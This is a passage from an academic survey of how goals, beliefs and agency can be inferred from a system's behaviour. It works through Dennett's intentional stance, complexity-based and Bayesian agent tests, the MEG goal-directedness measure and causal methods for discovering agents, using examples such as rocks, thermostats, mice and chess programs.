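People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what a person wants and how their choices fall short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help.

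Every reward function fits the policy with some planner. Three of the pairs are especially simple:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly this |
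| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Always does what they least want to do |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that all three are close to the shortest possible descriptions. In the shortest pair that fits the policy, applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy. A few more instructions then turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table. Each of these pairs is therefore longer than the shortest one by at most a small constant, provided the programming language can express such basic instructions briefly.

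The same reasoning applies to any sensible pair $(p,R)$. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back, we get a pair of about the same length with the opposite goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker player, Alice, who calls instead of folding. Her call is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win and think her cards are strong, or she may want to charm her opponent by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better.

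Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider correct is longer than the trivial ones. A realistic planner has to include every bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what those people would pay for goods, and a full description would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a sensible pair contains information about whoever judged it sensible. Their claim about length is a conjecture, since proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible pair.

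Counting computing time as well doesn't remove the trivial pairs. A planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner can avoid the time it takes to check every action by including a shortcut that detects this particular reward function and runs the policy directly. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, because each trivial pair has one very short part. Requiring the two parts to have similar lengths also fails, because a pair can use one trivial solution in some situations and another in the rest.

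Kosoy's measure avoids these pairs because it doesn't let the observer choose the planner. The score depends on how well the policy achieves the goal and how complex a policy has to be to do as well. If the reward is zero for everything, the simplest possible policy does equally well, so the score can't be positive. If the reward is for doing exactly what the policy does, the goal is about as complex as the policy and the score is close to zero. If the policy does the opposite of what the goal requires, almost any simple policy does at least as well. In the lock example, the policy that tries every key gets no credit for the goal of keeping the lock closed.

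This is an effective reply, but it agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's main conclusion that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. Kosoy assumes that an agent is good at getting what it wants, relative to the cost. That seems a fair assumption to build into a definition of agency, but it may give the wrong goals for a particular person. If someone has a strong and consistent bias, a goal that the bias happens to serve could score higher than their real goal.

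Kosoy conjectured that if two attributions both gave a policy a high enough score, acting on either would satisfy the other almost as well as possible, so this kind of ambiguity would be harmless. She later wrote that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might be true.

### The choice of programming language

Description complexity depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant can be as large as we like, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that somebody could invent a language in which their preferred attribution takes a single bit. The choice of language hardly matters for a system whose complexity far exceeds the constant, but it could decide the result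 for a system as simple as a thermostat.

The choice of language matters less for prediction than for action. Leike and Hutter note that when a predictor favors simpler hypotheses and guesses the digits of a computable sequence, its number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's description complexity. Changing the language therefore adds only a constant number of mistakes. The predictor sees each digit whatever it guesses, so it can learn from its mistakes, but an agent with a dogmatic prior avoids the actions that could correct it.

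This affects the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed in *Universal Intelligence*. They score a policy by the total reward it can expect in each computable environment $\mu$, and halve the weight of an environment for each extra bit in its description:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent that acts at random scores poorly because it can't exploit even the simplest patterns. A basic learner does better by recording which action has brought the most reward after each input and usually repeating that action. A learner that also remembers its previous action does better still, because it can succeed in an environment that gives reward only for alternating between two actions. The chess computer Deep Blue scores below the basic learner because it can only play chess.

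Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be small among highly intelligent agents if the language is simple. Leike and Hutter show that the effect can be large without that restriction. AIXI gets the highest possible score when measured in its own language, but an AIXI that uses an unsuitable language can score close to the minimum when measured in another.

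One response is to look for a natural choice of programming language. Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they can simulate one another, but his method has no solution. Another response is to accept a language only if short programs can translate between it and a standard language in both directions. Leike and Hutter calculated how long these programs must be for the language behind the dogmatic prior. Running the standard language on the dogmatic one takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is only about 7 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy that the prior protects. The rule therefore excludes dogmatic priors that protect complicated policies, but not ones that protect very simple policies such as "do nothing". It also doesn't specify which language should be the standard.

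Kosoy's score is less sensitive to the choice of language because it compares description lengths. Changing the language changes the score by at most a constant. Unless that constant is large, a favourable language can't raise the score of "do nothing" by much, because matching a policy that has a short description never takes a long description.

### Applying the restrictions to the four systems

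Kosoy's measure makes it easier to show that a system is not an agent than to show that it is one. Every policy does at least as well as itself, so its score can't exceed the length of its own description, whatever beliefs and goals the observer attributes to it. The rock's policy takes only a few bits to describe, and the thermostat's two rules take a few more, so an observer can give both low scores without examining any possible goals.

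The measure handles such systems better than a simpler proposal that treats a short description of behaviour as a sign of a goal. Under that proposal, the rock would look more like an agent than a policy for leaving mazes does, because always taking the same action has an even shorter description. The proposal does distinguish the maze policy from a table of unrelated responses, since the policy's description stays short however large the mazes are, while the table grows with them.

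Requiring reasonable beliefs and goals also does little to exclude the rock. If a rock likes to rest and believes it is in a good place to do so, its beliefs and goals are reasonable. Williams's theory can exclude the rock only because it has no parts with the function of perceiving or acting. The thermostat does have such a part. Williams says the metal strip in its sensor represents a range of temperatures, because its function is to bend in a particular way at those temperatures. But he gives a separate account of beliefs and desires, which are states between perception and action, and a simple thermostat has almost nothing between its sensor and its switch.

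A chess program that sometimes blunders can score well if playing at its level takes a lot of computation. But to confirm the score, an observer would have to prove that no program plays as well with less computation, and mathematicians can rarely prove such lower limits. The worked example assumed one. If the observer ignores the amount of computation, a short program that searches every game does at least as well, and the chess program gets no credit for the goal of winning. Legg and Hutter reject limits on resources as part of the definition of intelligence, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for a measure of intelligence, but a test for agents with limited computation needs to take those limits into account.

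The lookup table gets the same score as the planner, however many entries it has, because a policy's complexity is that of the simplest program that produces it. Leike and Hutter observe that a table of AIXI's actions for enough of its first turns would score almost as well as AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Williams excludes the table by assigning beliefs and desires to separate internal states, which the table doesn't have. Pautz objects that this could also exclude a thinker whose beliefs are spread across a neural network rather than held in separate states. Pautz suggests that consciousness might distinguish such a thinker from the table, but an observer would then also need a test for consciousness.

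## Calling a system an agent when that predicts it better

One way to judge whether a system has beliefs and goals is to ask whether attributing them to it helps predict what it does. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations, and that having beliefs involves nothing more.

### The intentional stance

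Dennett describes three ways to predict an object's behaviour, which he calls stances. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the object is made of, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the stove. The design stance assumes the object will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they may be wrong if the clock is broken. The intentional stance assumes the object is rational. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts it will act accordingly.

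Under Dennett's rule, the observer attributes to a system the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available, not just any beliefs that fit its behavior. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from a trusted friend. An observer who followed this rule couldn't say that Zambrano's umbrella carrier still expects rain after a hundred dry days.

Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room, which raises the same problem as the rock. Treating it as an agent adds no predictive power. We could say that it stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but we already knew it would stay there and chose the belief and desire to fit. The same reply applies to the trivial attributions described earlier.

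Dennett accepts the thermostat as a very simple believer. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment, so its states have little to do with heat in particular. If an engineer lets it see people shivering, teaches it some geography and has it buy its own fuel, fewer and fewer other interpretations of its states fit. Dennett finds no point between the thermostat and a human being at which real belief begins.

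### Whether the patterns are real

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that, on this view, whether people have beliefs seems to depend on who is predicting their behavior. Suppose Martians could predict everything people do by calculating the motion of every particle. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat.

Dennett replies that observers may choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. The Martians could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

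In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls a pattern in data real if the data can be compressed, meaning that some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars with some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if there are few errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer.

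Predicting a system by treating it as an agent can take far less work than calculating its physical behavior. Dennett imagines a chess computer built from trillions of cells in Conway's Game of Life. An observer could calculate every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or could work out White's best move. The second method is far quicker, but it fails if the program plays badly or if stray debris damages the machine. Dennett thinks it is often sensible to accept some errors in exchange for less work, and that scientists do so all the time.

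Dennett also accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same woman and predict her equally well overall, yet disagree about some momentous decision. Whichever observer got that decision wrong could treat the error as noise, as the other does with their own errors. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which beliefs she really has. Predictive success can therefore exclude the lectern and still leave open what a person believes.

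### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the proposal into a calculation. A device is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action directly from the history. An agent is a utility function together with a procedure for finding good actions. The observer gives weights to many devices $d$ and many utility functions $u$, and calculates how probable each group made the observed actions $a$, given the inputs $x$:

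$$M_d(a\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(a\mid x),\qquad M_g(a\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(a\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the policy of an agent with utility function $u$. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid a,x)=\frac{M_g(a\mid x)}{M_g(a\mid x)+M_d(a\mid x)}.$$

The agents can make mistakes. On each turn, an agent takes one of the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and one of the others with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If there are four possible actions and always exactly one best action, a sequence of $T$ actions with $m$ mistakes has the probability

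$$\pi_u(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{m}^{-1}\left(\frac13\right)^m.$$

Ten correct moves in a row have a probability of 1/11. A single mistake lowers this to 1/330.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right, along a path they chose, through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to the triangle's last move and the type of cell ahead of it. Four possible last moves and six types of cell make 24 situations, which allow more than 10<sup>14</sup> deterministic rules. The observer starts with no preference among the possible probabilities for the four moves in each situation. The agents know the map and have only four possible goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights.

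Suppose the triangle takes ten steps down a corridor towards a balloon, and each step is the only best move. The probability of these steps is about 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44, under the agents. Under the devices, it is 1/286 if the triangle is in the same situation at every step. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87 per cent. Turning a corner would raise this further, because the triangle would enter a new situation, in which each move has a probability of 1/4 under the devices, whereas an agent heading for the balloon would be likely to turn the right way.

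The table gives results for six paths. The middle columns show the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction. The odds are calculated from the difference between these columns.

| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to one for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 900 to one for an agent |
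| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 100,000 to one for an agent |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 100 billion to one for a device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to one for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to one for a device |

For the path along the walls, Orseau and colleagues print a final figure that implies odds of only about 30 million to one, which doesn't match their own probabilities.

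The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon gets much stronger odds of being an agent than the one that went straight to the magenta balloon, because its longer path supplied more evidence. The odds therefore measure the observer's confidence, not how well the system plans. The method also can't reject both descriptions. It gives the random path a 92 per cent probability of being a device, even though both groups predicted that path worse than giving each move a probability of 1/4, which would have scored 138.63.

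The result for the path with the change of destination depends on an extra assumption by Orseau and colleagues, that agents can switch goals with a probability that falls over time. Without switching, the agents' score is 92.14 and the same path is classified as a device, at odds of about a trillion to one. The path along the walls might also be classified differently if the list of goals included avoiding walls.

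### How the observer's assumptions decide the result

The choice of devices and goals can make a rock count as an agent. Suppose one of the four actions is to stay still, and one of the four goals is to be where the rock already is. After ten turns, the calculation is the same as for the corridor, so the rock has an 87 per cent chance of being an agent. An observer can prevent this by giving more weight to simple devices, such as one that always stays still.

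Orseau and colleagues propose a general version that does this, in which every computable device has a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits. But a device's program can contain a goal and instructions for pursuing it. If those instructions take $c$ bits and the observer weights goals by length in the same way, then

$$M_d(a\mid x)\ge 2^{-c}M_g(a\mid x).$$

The odds in favour of an agent can then never exceed $2^c$ to one, no matter how long the observer watches. With 20 bits of instructions, the limit is about a million to one.

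An observer could also penalise devices that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite problem. Almost everything may look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, while equivalent devices are penalised for the same computation. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. They don't derive the factor of two, and they describe the final probability as subjective.

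This version of the test partly supports Nozick. For Martians with unlimited computing power, treating a system as an agent would save at most a fixed number of bits. For people, who can't simulate every particle, it can save an enormous amount of work. But the Martians' shortest program for predicting a chess player might contain the goal of winning and a method for pursuing it, which is the sort of pattern Dennett means.

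The thermostat is a borderline case. "Start heating if the temperature is too low" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the target", so small changes in the weights could change the result. The test gives a clearer result for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Orseau and colleagues point out that one of its neural networks plays well without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device requires a long list of numbers, but its goal is easy to state. A lookup table that copied a planner would count as an agent for the same reason.

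### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's actions. To allow for systems of every level of skill, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves each attainable level of expected utility, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its skill.

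In environments where the current state contains everything relevant to the future, these policies have a simple form, which MacDermott and colleagues call soft-optimal:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a')}}.$$

Roughly, $Q_\beta(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing in the same way. When $\beta$ is 0, the policy is completely random. As $\beta$ increases, better actions become more likely, and a very large $\beta$ leaves only the best ones. If the system has $k$ options on each turn, its score for a utility function $U$ is

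$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac1k\right)\right].$$

For example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best prediction uses $\beta=\ln 2$, which gives the correct direction a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2), or 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a random guess, the average would be ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, and one that moved at random would have a MEG of 0.

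A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but note that one could give these policies a negative score instead. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ cancels the effect. A system that can't affect the outcome scores 0.

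If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score over a range of utility functions. This range must exclude any that depend on the system's own actions, because otherwise every deterministic policy could get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

The measure was tested in a small grid called CliffWorld. The system gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and 1 elsewhere. A wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. In one experiment, the goal was made wider and the score of an optimal policy was calculated. To search for an unknown goal, the researchers trained a neural network to represent the utility function.

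| Width of the goal in squares | MEG for the actual goal | MEG when the goal is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. This explains most of the fall in the second column, though the score rises slightly at the end. The scores in the third column stay high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so the search finds a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for. With a single goal square, the goal found by the search scored worse than the actual goal, probably because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best utility function.

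In another experiment, the policies sometimes made mistakes. The score for the actual goal was only 2.4 at an error rate of 0.1 and 0.20 at a rate of 0.5. The scores for an unknown goal were 26.1 and 2.9. One likely reason for the low scores is that a soft-optimal policy rarely makes a serious mistake, whereas these policies were as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. MEG could therefore underrate a planner with limited computation if it makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones.

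The measure also gives thermostats high scores. If only one of the two switch settings is right each time, every decision adds ln 2 to the score for keeping the room at the right temperature. A thousand decisions would score about 693, far more than any policy in the CliffWorld experiments. MacDermott and colleagues accept that larger problems allow higher scores, because larger problems provide more evidence. But MEG compares predictions based on a goal only with random guessing. A simple mechanical rule predicts the thermostat as well as the goal does, and Dennett's proposal, unlike MEG, takes such alternatives into account.

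### Later work on measuring goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. It measures how much more likely a policy is to come from picking a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it than from picking a policy at random. In some versions, only a few states or moves give a substantial reward, which favours policies that plan ahead.

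Researchers generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. They found optimal policies for half of them, used random policies for the rest, and trained a program to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state when it could have moved. Policies that the program rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often, so a rock would rank low even though its policy is optimal for some reward function.

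Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving feedback on one, ten or all of the word fragments in each text. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity on one set of problems could tell the kinds of training apart on another set. This shows that sparse feedback leaves a recognisable trace, but treating that trace as a sign of goals requires a further assumption.

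Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none, so that searching and wandering are equally good, and a stone that craves cheese but can't move. MEG is 0 in both cases. This seems acceptable for a measure of evidence, since a low score then means only that the behaviour doesn't reveal a goal.

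Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection is about how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The observer has to decide which of these to distinguish before calculating anything. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because the best move for each may depend on what it expects the other to do. They conclude that a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, which is compatible with Dennett's view that the fit is an objective fact.

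A method by Tom Everitt and colleagues separates a system's goals from its abilities. The researchers first test what a language model can do, then compare its behaviour on a task with the best it could achieve with those abilities. This would be a fairer test of a weak chess program than comparing it with perfect play.

### Goals without Bayesian beliefs

A system can pass these tests without being a Bayesian agent. The general framework of Orseau and colleagues allows agents to be uncertain and to learn by Bayes' rule, but the agents in their experiments know the map. MEG likewise evaluates actions by their effects in the actual environment. Passing these tests is evidence that a system pursues a goal, but little evidence of whether it assigns probabilities to different models of the world.

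Even a real Bayesian agent may be easier to predict without mentioning its beliefs. The newcomer with the umbrella starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the town is wet. Each rainy day multiplies these odds by 4, and each dry day divides them by 4. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the odds are above even. The newcomer therefore takes it exactly when there have been more rainy days than dry ones, and a device that counted the days could do the same.

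Attributing beliefs becomes more useful when the same beliefs explain many different actions. The newcomer's opinion of the weather might also affect what they wear, which bets they accept and whether they plan a picnic. Stating a separate rule for each action would take longer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* allows talk of wants only where it unifies otherwise unrelated episodes. It gives the example of an animal that seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations.

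### Whether agents behave in a special way

McGregor and colleagues' "no-go theorem" is that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some beliefs and goals. They present it as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. In their companion paper, they add that this approach assumes the observer already has well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

The theorem doesn't refute a comparison of probabilities, because a trivial goal can fit perfectly and still have too little weight to matter. But it does mean the result depends on which goals and devices the observer includes and how much weight each gets. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to tell which attributions are better. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by a belief that it must act exactly as it does, and suspect that limits on computation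 may help explain why.

The observer must also decide what counts as the system before testing it, although *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) suggests that predictive power could guide such choices too.

Describing a system as an agent may also predict it well at first and then fail in new situations. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) defends Dennett's account of agency. Rohin Shah replied that the account explains the human concept well but gives no reason to expect its predictions to keep succeeding in unfamiliar situations. jbkjr answered that an observer could require the attributed beliefs and goals to predict behaviour in new situations, but agreed that this would need further assumptions about how the system works. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the same weakness in MEG, where two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different action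 at the start leads them into different parts of the environment.

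## Testing whether behaviour adapts when the world is changed

Suppose someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches the machine on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the machine running. Levine uses this case to show that a thermostat moves the room toward its set temperature only while the equipment around it works in the usual way. A person operating the same switch would feel the cold draught and turn the machine off. The person and the thermostat might have behaved identically for years, in which case an observer could not tell them apart from even a complete record of those years, but could do so in a few minutes by changing what the switch does.

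### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build on this idea by proposing that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

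An observer can still say that the rock wants to stay still for its own sake, since no change in the effects of staying still would count against that. But a rock with this goal would never adapt, and the new definition counts only adaptation as evidence of agency.

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure using causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first directly changes the second. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$. One arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

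A ball that always rolled to the right would have the same graph. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a "mechanism" variable for each original variable, which describes the rule that produces it. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice is its policy, and the other two mechanisms are set by $p$ and $q$. An experimenter changes $p$ or $q$, runs many trials so that the mouse can learn about the change, and then records what it does. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$.

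| Change | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | What the mouse learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | Go right |
| The cheese is usually on the left ($q=0.1$) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Go left |
| The mouse usually slips ($p=0.25$) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Go left |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.3 | Go right |

The ball would go right in all four cases. The mouse's policy responds to both changes, so the graph gains an arrow from each of the other mechanisms to the policy.

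In a further experiment, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. In another, the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square regardless of what it chooses. The mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, which shows that its policy had depended on what its choices led to. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility.

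Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph under several assumptions. The most demanding is that the agent chooses optimally after every change. Under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions. It can also miscount agents, treating a robot and a human as one if they share the same utility.

### What counts as adapting

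A thermostat does not adapt to the air conditioner, but its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, while the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, so it is part of an agent. The finished policy generally would not change if the environment did, so it is not an agent by itself.

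They regard this as an insight, because simple systems often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. It also makes the definition very broad. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the plumber and rock together would adapt to a wider pipe, because the plumber would choose a bigger rock. An insect that can't learn may keep flying into a lamp, though natural selection could change its descendants' behaviour. With enough time and enough of a system's history included, an observer will find adaptation behind almost anything useful. A test therefore has to state in advance what belongs to the system and how long it has to adapt. For a test of the thermostat itself, it seems reasonable to exclude any adaptation that requires somebody to rebuild it.

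Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, distinguish several kinds of adaptation. A language model adapts contextually, by responding to the conversation so far while its parameters stay fixed. Some robotic grippers adapt parametrically, by adjusting their parameters after successes and failures. People can also adapt reflectively, by replacing a whole strategy. A system with fixed parameters can therefore still adapt if its actions depend on its history. The newcomer with the umbrella follows a single policy in the formal sense, since a policy specifies what to do after every possible history, but still acts differently when the weather changes.

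Adapting is better evidence for agency than failing to adapt is against it. A system may fail to adapt because it doesn't know about the change. An experimenter can tell a person that a switch now works backwards, but there may be no way to tell an unfamiliar object. Even an ideal Bayesian agent can fail to adapt, as Leike and Hutter's agent with a dogmatic prior did when it would not try a newly profitable action as long as its old habit brought in a little reward.

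### How adaptation reveals a causal model

Miehling and colleagues also require an agent to have a model of how its actions lead to outcomes. An observer who sees only behaviour can't check this directly, but Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the observer can infer the model from how the agent adapts, if it adapts well enough.

Their agent makes one decision, which an observer scores with a known utility function. The score depends on the decision and on variables in the environment that may affect one another. An experimenter can fix, shift or reverse a variable, hide some of the agent's observations, or choose among such changes at random. The agent knows which change is in force and responds with a policy. Its regret is the difference between the expected utility of this policy and that of the best possible one.

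If the agent has no regret under any of these changes, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$, they determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The result holds for almost all decision problems of this kind, and the exceptions require a precise coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely the utility varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy after each change.

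Levine illustrates the method with a choice between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose a doctor can prescribe an antibiotic, which cures only bacterial infections, or an antiviral, which cures only viral ones. A cure has a utility of 1 and a failure 0. An observer wants to find $r$, the probability that a chest infection is bacterial if the patient has had a flu vaccine.

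In this thought experiment, an experimenter tells the doctor how each case will arise. With probability $q$, the patient receives the vaccine and then catches an infection in the ordinary way. Otherwise the experimenter makes sure that the infection is viral. The antibiotic therefore works with probability $qr$, and the antiviral works with probability $1-qr$. The doctor should switch from one to the other at the value $q^*$ where these are equal:

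$$q^*r=1-q^*r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{1}{2q^*}.$$

If the doctor prescribes the antiviral when $q$ is below 0.625 and the antibiotic when it is above, then $r$ is 0.8. If $r$ were below 0.5, the doctor would never switch, and the experimenter would have to mix in bacterial infections instead. If the experimenter repeated the experiment with unvaccinated patients, the doctor might switch at about 0.83, which would make $r$ 0.6 for them. The difference would show that vaccination affects which kind of infection a patient has, so the experimenter would add an arrow from vaccination to infection type in the causal graph. The full proof repeats this step for every variable.

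The method tolerates mistakes. A doctor whose regret is at most 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, which would give estimates of $r$ between about 0.76 and 0.84.

But the observer has to know the utilities. If the doctor thought curing a bacterial infection was worth twice as much as curing a viral one, the switch would come where $2q^*r=1-q^*r$. The same switch at 0.625 would then imply that $r$ was about 0.53. This is the problem of state-dependent utility again, and controlling the environment doesn't remove it. Richens and Everitt avoid it by assuming the goal is known, and Levine notes that nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions.

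The theorem has two other important limits. It requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes, although Richens and Everitt expect that a smaller set would still reveal part of the model. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment variables the utility depends on, so it applies to diagnosing a patient but not to heating a room.

The agent in the theorem also knows what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) studies the harder case in which the agent doesn't know. It describes a planner that assigns probabilities to both the state of the world and the changes that may have occurred, which is closer to what a Bayesian agent does.

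### How pursuing many goals reveals a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) let actions have lasting effects. They give the agent new goals instead of changing the environment.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with at most $n$ subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The agent follows a deterministic policy and doesn't have to satisfy any axioms of rational preference.

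For example, a robot can pull a sticky drawer, which opens with an unknown probability $p$. An observer gives it a goal that it can achieve either by pressing a left button and then having the drawer open at most $r$ times in ten pulls, or by pressing a right button and then having it open more than $r$ times. The first button it presses shows which result it treats as more likely. If $p$ is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so an optimal robot presses the right button when $r$ is 6 and the left button when $r$ is 7. This switch implies that $p$ is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pulls would narrow the range.

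Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate that an observer extracts from the policy. Richens and colleagues prove that

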